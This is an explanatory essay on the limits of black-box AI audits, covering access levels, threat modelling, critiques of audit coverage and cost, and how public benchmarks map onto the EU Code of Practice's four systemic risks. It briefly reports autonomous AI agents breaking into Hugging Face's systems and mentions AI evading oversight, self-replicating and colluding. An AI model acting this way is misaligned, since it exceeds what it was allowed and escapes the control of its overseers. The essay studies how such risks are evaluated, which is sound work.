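# The limits of black-box AI audits: threat coverage, forward-looking risk analysis and cost

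## What a black-box audit is, and what it is said to do badly

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, against stated criteria. Someone outside the company usually carries it out. An audit may check whether a system complies with a law, test a developer's claims about a product, or look for flaws before customers encounter them. In a black-box audit, the auditor chooses inputs to send to the system and sees only the outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

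A black-box audit tests an AI system using only its inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor might open an ordinary account on a company's public chatbot website, write two thousand prompts, and grade the replies to find out how often the chatbot helps with scams and whether it gives dangerous medical advice. The auditor never sees how the chatbot arrived at a reply, what text it learned from, or what the company found in its own tests. Critics think these audits cover too few of the ways AI could harm society, reveal little about future risk, and cost too much when done thoroughly. Defenders think they are the cheapest and most widely usable check available.

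Some people use the word "audit" more strictly than others. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by checking models and methods against specific desiderata. Testing a chatbot through an ordinary account fits that definition, but it does not fit what Brundage and colleagues call frontier AI auditing, which requires "deep, secure access to non-public information" about the developer. They would call the test an evaluation, meaning a measurement of some of the system's properties. The label matters mostly because a reader who hears that a chatbot "passed an audit" may imagine far more access than the auditor had.

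Auditors also differ in their relationship to the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who work for the company, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. A journalist who tests a system without telling the company has little more than the public interface. More independent auditors therefore tend to have less access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often depend on black-box interaction with deployed systems, while internal teams may see the model's internals and the training process.

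### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues take the terms black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing, and add their own term, "outside-the-box". These terms apply to the chatbot as follows.

An auditor with **black-box access** writes prompts and reads the model's replies. This is enough to run a fixed set of test questions, write attacks by hand, and run automated searches for bad replies, guided only by the model's outputs.

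**Grey-box access** adds some internal information, most commonly the probability that the model gave to each word it might have written next. If the chatbot refuses to write a phishing email, these probabilities may show that it was almost as likely to comply, which a black-box auditor couldn't tell from the refusal alone.

**White-box access** lets an auditor inspect the whole model: its weights (the numbers that training adjusted), its activations (the values it computes while processing a prompt) and its gradients (how its output would change if the weights changed slightly). The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether an ability it seemed to lack comes back.

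**Outside-the-box access** covers information about the model's development and deployment, such as training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. It is a separate kind of access rather than a higher level, since an auditor can have it without being able to query the model at all. Something close to this happened after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, and that they could not query the main model involved in the breach.

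Authors define the levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues include it in white-box access. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as white-box access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats it as grey-box. Readers therefore can't tell exactly what access an auditor had if the audit report gives only the colour of the box.

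The term "black-box" covers quite different situations. The public chatbot is a model wrapped in software that may filter inputs and outputs and limit how many prompts an account can send. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, such guardrails can hide the limits of what the model can do, and rate limits may leave the evaluator with too few results for statistical significance. A developer could instead let an auditor query the model before release, or query a version with most of its safeguards switched off. The auditor sees only inputs and outputs in all of these cases, but what they learn could differ a great deal.

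### Threat models

The auditor needs to know what to look for before writing any prompts. A threat model describes one way harm could happen: who or what causes it, what access and capabilities they have, what steps they take, and who is harmed. In one threat model for the chatbot, a fraudster with an ordinary account asks it for messages that imitate a bank's help desk, sends them to thousands of customers, and collects the passwords of those who answer. The auditor can turn this into a test, such as two hundred differently worded requests for such messages and a scale for grading how convincing the results are.

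The term "threat model" implies an attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses threat modeling in this sense for misuse, to identify plausible routes from a system's powerful capabilities to harm and assess what those capabilities offer a given threat actor. But some harms have no attacker, such as a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot, which Brundage and colleagues count among the risks an audit should consider. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the same point about the term, and calls its own method "risk pathway modeling" to stress that it maps pathways and does not aim to quantify the risk. A broader usage that doesn't require an attacker is more useful for auditing, because an auditor who lists only attackers will miss harms like emotional dependence.

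All such pathways together make up the threat surface. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use the term "societal threat landscape" for the whole set of routes, direct and indirect, from AI systems to possible harm to society or the natural world. An audit's coverage is the share of that set it examines. The auditor of the chatbot can count the threat models they tested, but nobody has a complete list to divide that number by, and Wisakanto and colleagues think it is impossible to list every way AI could cause harm.

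### The four complaints

Wisakanto and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, make their complaints in the course of a wider review. They go through six approaches to assessing AI risk, including benchmarks, red teaming (adversarial testing) and developers' own scaling policies, and find serious gaps in all of them. On black-box audits they make four charges:

- The audits cover little of the societal threat surface.
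- They give poor support to prospective risk analysis, the estimation of harms that have not happened yet.
- They become "prohibitively resource-intensive" when auditors attempt thorough coverage of an advanced system.
- Each one tends to include only a small set of threat models.

They add that auditors rarely start from a specific property of the system, such as its knowledge of biology, and ask what harm could result.

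Three of the four charges, those about coverage, cost and the number of threat models per audit, seem to be one complaint about budgets. If the chatbot's auditor tests five threat models, coverage is almost inevitably low, but testing five hundred would be expensive. The charge about prospective analysis is separate. An auditor who had tested every way today's chatbot could cause harm might still know little about the same chatbot after the company connects it to users' bank accounts.

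It is also unclear how much of this is due to black-box access. An auditor who holds the model's weights must still choose which threats to study, hire people who understand them, and stop when the budget runs out. Wisakanto and colleagues write more generally in the same paper that an assessor of a complex system can study a few threats in depth or cover many, but can rarely do both. If so, greater access might help an auditor learn more about each threat without much changing the number of threats covered.

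### The comparison table

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* has an appendix that rates nine methods as high, medium or low on nine criteria, and this is the closest the paper comes to giving evidence for its charges. One of the nine is the paper's own method, probabilistic risk assessment, which comes from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors using it trace chains of events from a system's properties to harms in the world and estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is. The table below gives the paper's ratings for six of the methods on four of the criteria. A safety case, in the fifth row, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

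| Method | Coverage of threat surface | Supports prospective analysis | Fine grain | Enforces objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical narrow audit | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Deep bespoke audit | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Scalable audit | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Model evaluations | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Safety cases | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | High | High | Medium | Low |

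At first sight, the ratings support two of the criticisms. No audit of any type is rated above low for prospective analysis, and only the scalable type reaches medium for coverage. The paper's own method is rated high on both.

There are several reasons not to lean on this. The only key to the table is a legend, which explains that the scores show how far each method fulfils a criterion. Wisakanto and colleagues give no scoring protocol, so a reader cannot tell where low coverage ends and medium begins, or which actual audits the ratings describe. The people doing the rating also designed the method that comes out best. (To their credit, they rate it low for objectivity, below every kind of audit.)

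The table's rows sort audits by depth and scale, and none is labelled "black-box". A deep bespoke audit might well include white-box work, yet it still gets a low score for coverage. If the ratings are right, examining a system more deeply does not by itself widen coverage, which is slightly at odds with the claim about black-box audits.

The complaints also apply to the winning method. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on subjective judgment and that its estimates may not be perfectly reproducible. They also say that it requires substantial resources, which can be prohibitive for organisations with limited capacity or time, and that restricted access to a closed commercial system can significantly reduce the quality of the assessment. The method is only partly an alternative to testing, since it uses test results as one of its inputs. For example, an assessor estimating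 the risk of bank fraud through the chatbot could use the black-box auditor's figure for how often the chatbot agrees to write the messages.

Wisakanto and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues for the charges about coverage and prospective analysis, but the cited paper gives these charges limited support. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only outputs will miss failures and struggle to explain or repair the ones they find. They do not measure the coverage of any audit. Their closest remark is that evaluators who know nothing about a system's deployment are worse placed to assess its broader effects on society. This supports the view that a black-box auditor sees less of each threat, but it is not evidence about how many threats the auditor examines. Wisakanto and colleagues cite no source for the charges about cost and small sets of threat models.

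All four criticisms could still be true. They read like the considered impressions of people who know the field, and some are plausible, but they aren't supported by a count of threat models or a figure for costs.

### The case for black-box access

Cen and Alur, both computer scientists, view black-box access much more favorably. They describe it as scalable, prospective, and less resource-intensive than the alternatives, and they argue that auditors should have at least this level of access.

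They argue for the minimum by elimination. A company could show an auditor its training data, its training procedure, the architecture of its model without the weights, or the finished model. Each of the first three is compatible with many different finished models. For example, two developers could train on identical text and end up with chatbots that behave differently because they made other choices differently. An auditor who had read all the training data still could not say how the chatbot answers a request for a phishing email. Access to the finished model settles that question, and black-box access is the weakest form of such access.

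Cen and Alur think the earlier stages have some value to an auditor. They recount that around 2017, one objective in Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that examining the training procedure earlier might have led the company to reconsider.

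The remaining advantages are practical. A company can allow queries without handing over trade secrets or private data. Because the audit does not depend on how the system works inside, an auditor can send the same two thousand prompts to next month's version of the chatbot or to a competitor's. Machines are also easier to test than people, since an auditor can query a chatbot as many times as needed. To test a firm's human recruiters for discrimination in the same way, an auditor would have to assemble them all and have them evaluate sample applications, and the recruiters could misreport whom they would hire.

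Cen and Alur overstate the case when they write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. This assumes that the auditor is querying the same system the public uses, and that the system behaves the same way under test. Cen and Alur themselves say in their closing section that ensuring audit evidence reflects a system's behaviour once deployed is an unsolved problem.

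They also give the idea of an audit a precise form. Write *f* for the chatbot, so that *f*(*x*) is its reply to prompt *x*, and let *g* express a requirement in such a way that the chatbot complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. A ceiling on the worst reply, for example, would be

*g*(*f*) = max over *x* in *S* of *ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *x*) − *η*

where *S* is the set of prompts that matter, *ℓ* scores the harm in a reply and *η* is the most harm the rule allows. A single prompt in *S* that draws a worse reply puts the chatbot in breach. The black-box auditor has a finite number of prompts and replies, and must decide from them whether *g*(*f*) is above zero. If the law presumes compliance, the auditor needs enough evidence to overturn the presumption, and the company gains by disclosing as little as possible. If the law presumes non-compliance, the company has a reason to help.

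This formula also helps explain why the two papers differ so sharply about cost and scale. Cen and Alur treat *g*, what an audit should test for, as already decided so that they can concentrate on how to carry out the audit. Their main example is a New York City law that requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and specifies the statistics, such as the rates at which a tool selects applicants of each sex and race. They say it is not clear that an auditor needs more than black-box access for that task. The harm shows up in the outputs, and sampling is enough to estimate the rates.

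For Cen and Alur, an audit scales when an auditor can apply one *g* to many systems, many times. Wisakanto and colleagues ask how many different *g*'s have been tested. An auditor who runs the bank-fraud test on ten chatbots every week has an audit that scales well but covers only one threat model. Black-box tests might each cost little but be prohibitively expensive in total.

Adding requirements also makes a false alarm more likely, as Cen and Alur acknowledge, because each test has some chance of raising one. If a chatbot complies with twenty requirements, and the auditor checks each with an independent test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The auditor can lower each test's false-alarm rate, but will then need more queries to catch real breaches at the same rate.

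"Prospective" is similarly ambiguous. Cen and Alur use it to mean that an auditor can test a system before release or on situations that have not arisen yet, while Wisakanto and colleagues use it to mean a forward-looking analysis of harms in the world.

Cen and Alur say that black-box access cannot reveal the developers' intentions, whether the developers followed good practice, or some of what a court would need to give an injured person redress. For these purposes they would add grey-box access or information from other sources, though they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary.

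Two years later the matter remained open. Goyal and colleagues, writing in November 2026 with Cen as a co-author, set the view that black-box access is a necessary minimum beside the view that it is insufficient for rigorous audits. As slogans these do not conflict, since something can easily be both necessary and insufficient, and Cen and Alur say as much about their own minimum. The real disagreement is over how much an auditor can learn from the minimum, and at what price. That is largely a matter of fact:

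- How much of the threat surface can anyone test by sending queries, and how much of it have existing tests reached?
- How many threat models does an actual audit include, and how do auditors choose them?
- What does one more threat model cost in queries, expert time and money, and how far can automation bring that down?
- Which failures escape an auditor who sees only outputs, and when would the same budget find more if it bought access instead of further queries?
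- How well do results from today's system, under test conditions, predict harm from wider use, from modified versions and from later models?

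## Listing the threats to society and finding which ones queries can test

An auditor who starts by writing prompts will mostly test the threats that are easy to write prompts for. Listing the threats first lets the auditor see which ones the prompts leave out. For the public chatbot, the list might start with scams, dangerous medical advice and emotional dependence, and could run to hundreds of entries. The auditor can draw it up from a catalogue of known risks, a law, or the properties of the chatbot.

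### Starting from a catalogue

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracts 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks and classifies each by cause and by effect. The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The classification by effect sorts risks into seven areas, including discrimination, privacy violations, misinformation and weapons development. The database's home page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Initiative), divides these areas into 24 subdomains. For each subdomain, an auditor can ask whether the chatbot could cause that kind of harm.

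A merged catalogue is useful mainly because it includes risks that any one author forgot. Even the most thorough framework in the first version, released in 2024, mentioned only 70% of the risks, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. Slattery told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that 65% of the risks in that version arose after deployment and 10% before. A list that covers only the model in the laboratory would therefore miss many risks.

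However, the catalogue contains only risks that have already been published. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine new frameworks added about 200 risk categories, which suggests that the catalogue is still some way from complete. The entries are also only categories, so an auditor who finds "fraud" there still has to turn it into specific threat models.

The catalogue also doesn't provide a total number of threats against which to measure coverage. Slattery and colleagues built it partly because authors use different words for the same concerns, so several of its 1,725 entries may describe one threat. A single broad entry may also cover dozens of threats. If an auditor tests five threat models, 5/1,725, or 0.3%, is therefore not a meaningful measure of coverage. The catalogue doesn't rank its entries either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative keeps expert opinion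 on severity and reports of real incidents in separate datasets.

### Starting from the law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models so capable that their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread widely. A Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that a developer who follows it enjoys a presumption of compliance. Developers who follow it must assess four named risks, which Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, define roughly as follows:

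- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk: the model enables attacks or accidents involving such materials.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large and sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical systems.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

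A legal list of threats is short, and someone is accountable for every item on it, so an auditor who leaves out cyber offence will have to explain why.

The list's shortness is also a problem, because it leaves out some threats to society. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the four risks as a mandatory floor, because the Code also tells developers to look for other systemic risks, starting from what the model can do. But a risk found this way counts only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The bank-fraud threat might well fail the first condition. Older and weaker models can also write a passable message from a bank's help desk, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most capable ones. Poor working conditions for content moderators are even further from the four named risks, and an auditor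 hired to check "the Code's risks" could check them all without looking at those working conditions.

### Starting from the system

Wisakanto and colleagues begin with the system itself. Their taxonomy has four top-level categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about, such as cybersecurity or human psychology.
- Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings through which it acts.
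- Impact domains are where the effects land: on individuals, on society or on the biosphere.

Four finer levels sit below these, ending in single hazards. In one example, which suits the chatbot, an assessor takes "phishing" from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, and derives from it the new hazard of AI-driven phishing aimed at particular people. The assessor files this under the system's knowledge of psychology and cognitive science.

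To find less familiar threats, the assessor uses bottleneck analysis, which means raising one aspect of the system to the highest level plausible for it, holding the rest fixed, and asking what becomes possible. For example, the assessor might start with the affordances of the chatbot, which currently only writes text. Suppose the company gave it the widest plausible access, including users' email and the power to make payments from their bank accounts. Its abilities would be unchanged, but a forged invoice in someone's inbox could now lead to a payment. If the assessor instead leaves the tools alone and raises the chatbot's knowledge of psychology, the new threats include scam messages tailored to one victim's worries.

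The assessor also checks each aspect for hazards of competence, such as the chatbot writing a convincing scam, and hazards of incompetence, such as the chatbot misreading a question about a drug dose. Wisakanto and colleagues expect hazards of competence to cause the larger harms, and think they are harder to find because standard measures such as accuracy mostly detect failures.

This is the only one of the three starting points that requires an auditor to consider what the system might become. Wisakanto and colleagues mostly admit its limits. The hazards at the bottom of the taxonomy are illustrations, and assessors must add their own. The method deliberately favors breadth over depth, because a mediocre answer to the right question is considered more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. The categories overlap on purpose, so the number of boxes ticked is no better a measure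 of coverage than the MIT catalogue. The "highest plausible level" is a matter of judgment, so two teams could produce rather different lists for the same chatbot, especially if neither knows what tools the company plans to add.

A list of threats can also come from the people a system affects. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by journalists, law firms, regulators and others. They call the first stage of an audit "harms discovery", and found that academic studies rarely focused on it. In one exception, researchers studying child-welfare algorithms ran workshops with affected families and front-line workers. Journalists often begin from public tips. People may report harms that no taxonomy contains, though usually only after those harms have begun.

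An assessor could reasonably start by listing threats based on the chatbot's properties, then check the list against the 24 subdomains, mark the four legal risks as compulsory, and add whatever users have complained about. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a similar process and name the AI Risk Repository as one of the sources assessors should use.

### How much of the legal list did public tests reach?

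An auditor who has a list of threats can check which ones existing tests already examine. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for the Code of Practice. They searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that the companies used. They excluded tests of coding and mathematics and chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. The largest was MMLU, which consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for falsehoods. The others were Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that Prandi and colleagues added although no company document mentioned it.

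A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tagged every question with whichever of the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities it tested. A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as stating falsehoods as fact ("hallucinating"). To check the tagging, experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

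Finally, Prandi and colleagues connected the tags to the four risks. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so they decided this themselves. They then added up the tags for each risk and divided by the number of questions. The last column below shows the tag closest to the risk itself.

| Risk | Tags counted | Reported share | Tags closest to the risk |
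|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN capabilities) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber capabilities) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading human oversight) |

Readers can learn almost nothing about manipulation from the 88.2% figure. Most of it comes from 104,640 tags for hallucination and 56,249 for discriminatory bias, both of which the researchers count as components of manipulation. MMLU supplies most of the hallucination tags because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, so an ordinary chemistry question can count as a test for harmful manipulation. The 642 tags for manipulation itself amount to 0.3% of the questions. The 88.2% also isn't strictly a share of questions, since a question with two relevant tags counts twice.

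The three small shares are inflated in the same way. More than half of the CBRN tags are for a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and nearly all of those come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge. Of the 844 tags for loss of control, 813 are for misalignment with human values, and Prandi and colleagues say that these mostly mark questions about ethical theory from philosophy exams. They describe their estimates of the gaps as conservative, which seems right for these six benchmarks. The most convincing part of the study is that they found no questions about evading oversight, self-replication, automated AI research, or AI systems colluding or coming into conflict with each other.

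Even with perfect tagging, the share of questions about a threat would be a weak measure of coverage, because it depends on how many questions there are about everything else. An auditor who wrote a thousand excellent questions about biological weapons would raise the CBRN share only from 1.7% to 2.2%. Deleting the bias questions would also raise it, without testing anything new. A better measure is whether there are enough good tests of a given threat to reach a judgment about it. For the bank-fraud threat, two hundred requests might be enough. For a threat that unfolds over a long series of actions, one careful simulation could be more informative than ten thousand multiple-choice questions.

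The choice of benchmarks also matters. Prandi and colleagues' own survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using a test listed as SecureBio, but it is not among the six benchmarks. They also left out confidential evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Some tests are reasonably kept private, because questions about weapons could give useful information to people who would misuse it, and published questions tend to leak into training data, so a model may have memorised the answers. Prandi and colleagues reply that private tests are not part of a standardised system of public accountability. That is a fair point about compliance, but it doesn't mean that nobody has run the tests.

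### A year later

By September 2026 Emmerson and colleagues had a public index covering all four of the Code's risks. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, and used the MIT repository to match each benchmark to specific harms and each harm to one of the four risks. This links benchmarks to risks more closely than the mapping that turned exam questions into tests for manipulation, although they accept that experts could disagree about the matches.

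They test each item in three steps, using only the model's inputs and outputs. First they put the item to the model in its original form, but they leave that result out of the final score in case the model saw the question in training. Then they vary the wording, tone or framing while trying to keep the harm the same. Finally they place the request in a simulated deployment, with invented documents, an earlier conversation and some pressure to complete a task. Scoring each item by its worst result instead of the average lowers models' safety scores by 14 to 37 points.

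The index has about 0.6% as many items as the Bench-2-CoP corpus but is far more informative about these four risks, which is another reason not to measure coverage by counting questions. In the results Emmerson and colleagues report, seven of the nine developers score lowest on harmful manipulation, the risk that appeared 88% covered a year earlier. The benchmarks for different risks may differ in difficulty, so these scores don't prove that models are worst at resisting manipulation requests. A human rater checked whether a sample of the rewritten items still tested the original harm; 83% passed overall, and the manipulation items had the lowest pass rate.

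It is hard to say how much changed in a year. Prandi and colleagues already mention safety benchmarks outside their six, such as HarmBench, so part of the improvement comes from choosing more relevant tests rather than inventing new ones. Coverage also remains uneven, and Emmerson and colleagues warn that the index may represent some harms weakly or leave them out.

### What developers and outsiders report

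The Code's four risks leave out most of the everyday social effects of AI. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) looked at seven of these: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. They read 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most by outsiders.

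Scores for the detail of reporting on each dimension ranged from 0 to 3, where 0 meant nothing, 1 a vague mention, 2 results without much method, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Labour conditions appeared in only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%).

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates how much better third-party evaluations are. A release report gets a score on all seven dimensions, with a zero for each one it ignores. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for evaluations on each dimension, and kept only those that had passed peer review, so a paper found in a search for bias evaluations was unlikely to score zero on bias. The comparison does show that detailed evaluations of bias, sensitive content and unequal performance exist, and that readers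 will often have to look outside the developer's own report for them.

Like a count of benchmark questions, these scores don't measure the quality of the tests. Reuel and colleagues measured reporting and state that they did not judge whether the evaluations were sound. They also excluded effects on society as a whole, such as inequality and concentrated authority, because these depend on how people deploy a model. And they left out evaluations carried out with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, because those deal with subjects such as biosecurity that fall outside the seven dimensions. The study therefore covers only part of AI testing. It covers a different part of the threat surface from *Bench-2-CoP*, and neither study includes the confidential work.

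### Sorting the list

The auditor can now ask what a reply from the chatbot could reveal about each threat on the list. Some threats consist of bad replies, so queries test them directly. Others involve replies but also depend on people, tools or other systems. A third group is unrelated to the content of any single reply.

| Group | Threat | What queries can show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
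| Testable by query | Scam messages that imitate a bank | How often the chatbot writes them, and how convincing they are | Little, for this question |
| Testable by query | Dangerous medical advice | The error rate on chosen questions | A qualified person to grade the replies |
| Testable by query | Worse answers for some groups of users | Differences between matched prompts | Knowledge of who uses the chatbot |
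| Partly testable | Help with biological weapons | What the model knows and will disclose | Studies of whether it makes people more capable |
| Partly testable | Mass manipulation | How the model responds to requests for persuasive text | Evidence of reach and of effects on people |
| Partly testable | Loss of control | Behaviour in simulated tasks | Evidence about real deployments |
| Partly testable | Leaks of personal data | Some of the leaks | Training data, to see what else could leak |
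| Invisible to queries | Moderators' working conditions | Nothing | Interviews, contracts and pay records |
| Invisible to queries | Energy use | Nothing reliable | Records of computing and electricity |
| Invisible to queries | The company's security practices | Nothing reliable | An inspection of the company |
| Invisible to queries | Use of unreleased models inside the company | Nothing | Internal logs and staff interviews |
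| Invisible to queries | Accumulated or correlated harm | The size of one small harm, at most | Usage data, and a list of who relies on the model |
| Invisible to queries | Concentration of power | Nothing | Economic and political evidence |

Whether queries can test a threat depends on how the auditor words it. Reuel and colleagues distinguish evaluations of the model itself from evaluations of effects on people and society, and give bias as an example of both. An auditor can measure stereotypes in the chatbot's replies with queries alone, but showing that those stereotypes contribute to systematic discrimination requires evidence about what employers or landlords do with the replies.

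Wisakanto and colleagues describe a similar decline in testability. They follow hazards from a system's internal workings to its interactions with other systems, then to its surroundings, and finally to their spread through society. The further along this chain a hazard lies, the harder it is to run a meaningful test or spot early warning signs. Collusion between AI agents is a difficult middle case because it can't appear when an auditor questions only one agent.

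Queries can't test the "invisible" threats at the bottom of the table. If an auditor asks the chatbot how well its developer guards the model's weights, it may answer confidently, but the answer should not count as evidence. Other methods can reach many of these threats without access to a model. Birhane and colleagues use the term "ecosystem audits" for studies of the communities and institutions around a system, including the environmental damage it causes and the labour behind it. Auditors outside universities use interviews, public records requests and forensic analysis. Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, has investigated the working conditions of content moderators.

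Some harms may be impossible to audit. Birhane and colleagues give as examples the concentration of corporate power and the chilling effect of surveillance, in which people change their behaviour because they might be watched. These harms are gradual, and an audit needs a specific target and a stated expectation to check it against. Birhane and colleagues think advocates will probably need moral or rights-based arguments in such cases. An auditor can still help a little, for instance by counting the hospitals that depend on one developer, but testing can't determine how much dependence is too much.

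### Harms that build up across society

Accumulated harm is the easiest entry on the list to mistake for something queries can test, because it consists of replies. The compliance rule in the previous section set a ceiling *η* on the harm in any one reply. Let *n*(*x*) be the number of times people send the prompt *x*. If small harms simply add up, the total is

*H* = Σ *n*(*x*) · *ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *x*)

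where the sum runs over all prompts and *ℓ* again scores the harm in a reply. Suppose that the ceiling is 1 and that the chatbot slants its answers on some question very slightly, so that each reply scores 0.001. Every reply passes by a factor of a thousand. After a hundred million such replies, the total is 100,000, as much as 100,000 replies at the legal limit.

An auditor can use queries to estimate *ℓ*, if a harm that small is measurable at all, but not *n*, which is in the company's usage logs. The simple sum may also be wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that harms can fade as they spread through society, combine and grow, or concentrate in particular places. Other sources of information might cancel out a slanted answer, or people might repeat it to others and to other chatbots.

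Correlated harm is difficult to detect by testing one company at a time. Imagine ten lenders, each of which wrongly turns down 5% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten turn down the same sound applicant is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten rely on the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, the chance is 5%. An auditor who tests one lender finds the same 5% rate in both cases, though in the second case the applicants who are wrongly turned down can't borrow from any of the ten.

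Queries could reveal this if the auditor sent identical applications to all ten lenders. It would be hard to find out which lenders share a model and to get permission to test them. An audit of a single product, however deep, would not cover the others.

### Is the gap due to access or priorities?

Sorting the threats helps show how much of the low coverage is due to black-box access, a question the first section left open. For any untested threat, the auditor can ask whether someone with only an account could have run a useful test. If so, the gap comes from priorities, money or skill.

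By this check, much of the shortage that *Bench-2-CoP* found reflects priorities rather than the limits of black-box access. Emmerson and colleagues have since tested 18 models for all four risks through inputs and outputs. Their results are incomplete evidence about loss of control, but they go well beyond the zero questions that *Bench-2-CoP* found. Academic audits most often study bias, which almost a third of the product and model audits reviewed by Birhane and colleagues mention in their abstracts. Black-box access also does not explain why outside evaluators, as Reuel and colleagues found, concentrate on well-known American and, to a lesser extent, Chinese models and leave whole categories of less popular ones largely unexamined.

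Environmental reporting shows developers' priorities most clearly. Reuel and colleagues scored it out of 3, and the average fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025. Those groups are small, but the decline after 2023 also appears in the wider data. Developers evidently know how to produce these figures, because some of them used to publish them. One of the ten developer representatives they interviewed said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies preferred to report nothing. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

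For outsiders, the same gap is also caused by a lack of access. They cannot work out a model's energy use without knowing how much computing it took, and its emissions depend on where the data centres are. An interviewee complained that some computing providers won't disclose even a zip code. The lack of access is also a matter of priorities, because the developer has the information and chooses not to share it.

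Reuel and colleagues think privacy and labour conditions get little attention partly because reliable evaluation methods don't exist, so even a developer willing to evaluate them would struggle.

The criticism of low coverage therefore applies more to AI testing in general than to black-box access in particular. Where access is the obstacle, deeper access to the model often doesn't solve the problem. White-box access may well improve the evidence on partly testable threats such as loss of control, but a model's weights contain no record of what its moderators earned, how the company guards its servers or how many people asked a given question last month. Auditors need outside-the-box access to assess those threats.

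## Choosing which threat models a single audit will test

Even after setting aside the threats that can't be tested with queries, the chatbot's auditor has far more entries than there is time to test, and most of them are too vague to test as written. An auditor can't work out which prompts to write from the word "discrimination" alone. The auditor has to turn an entry into a threat model, add a rule for deciding whether the chatbot passes, and then choose which of the resulting tests to run.

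### From an entry on the list to a test

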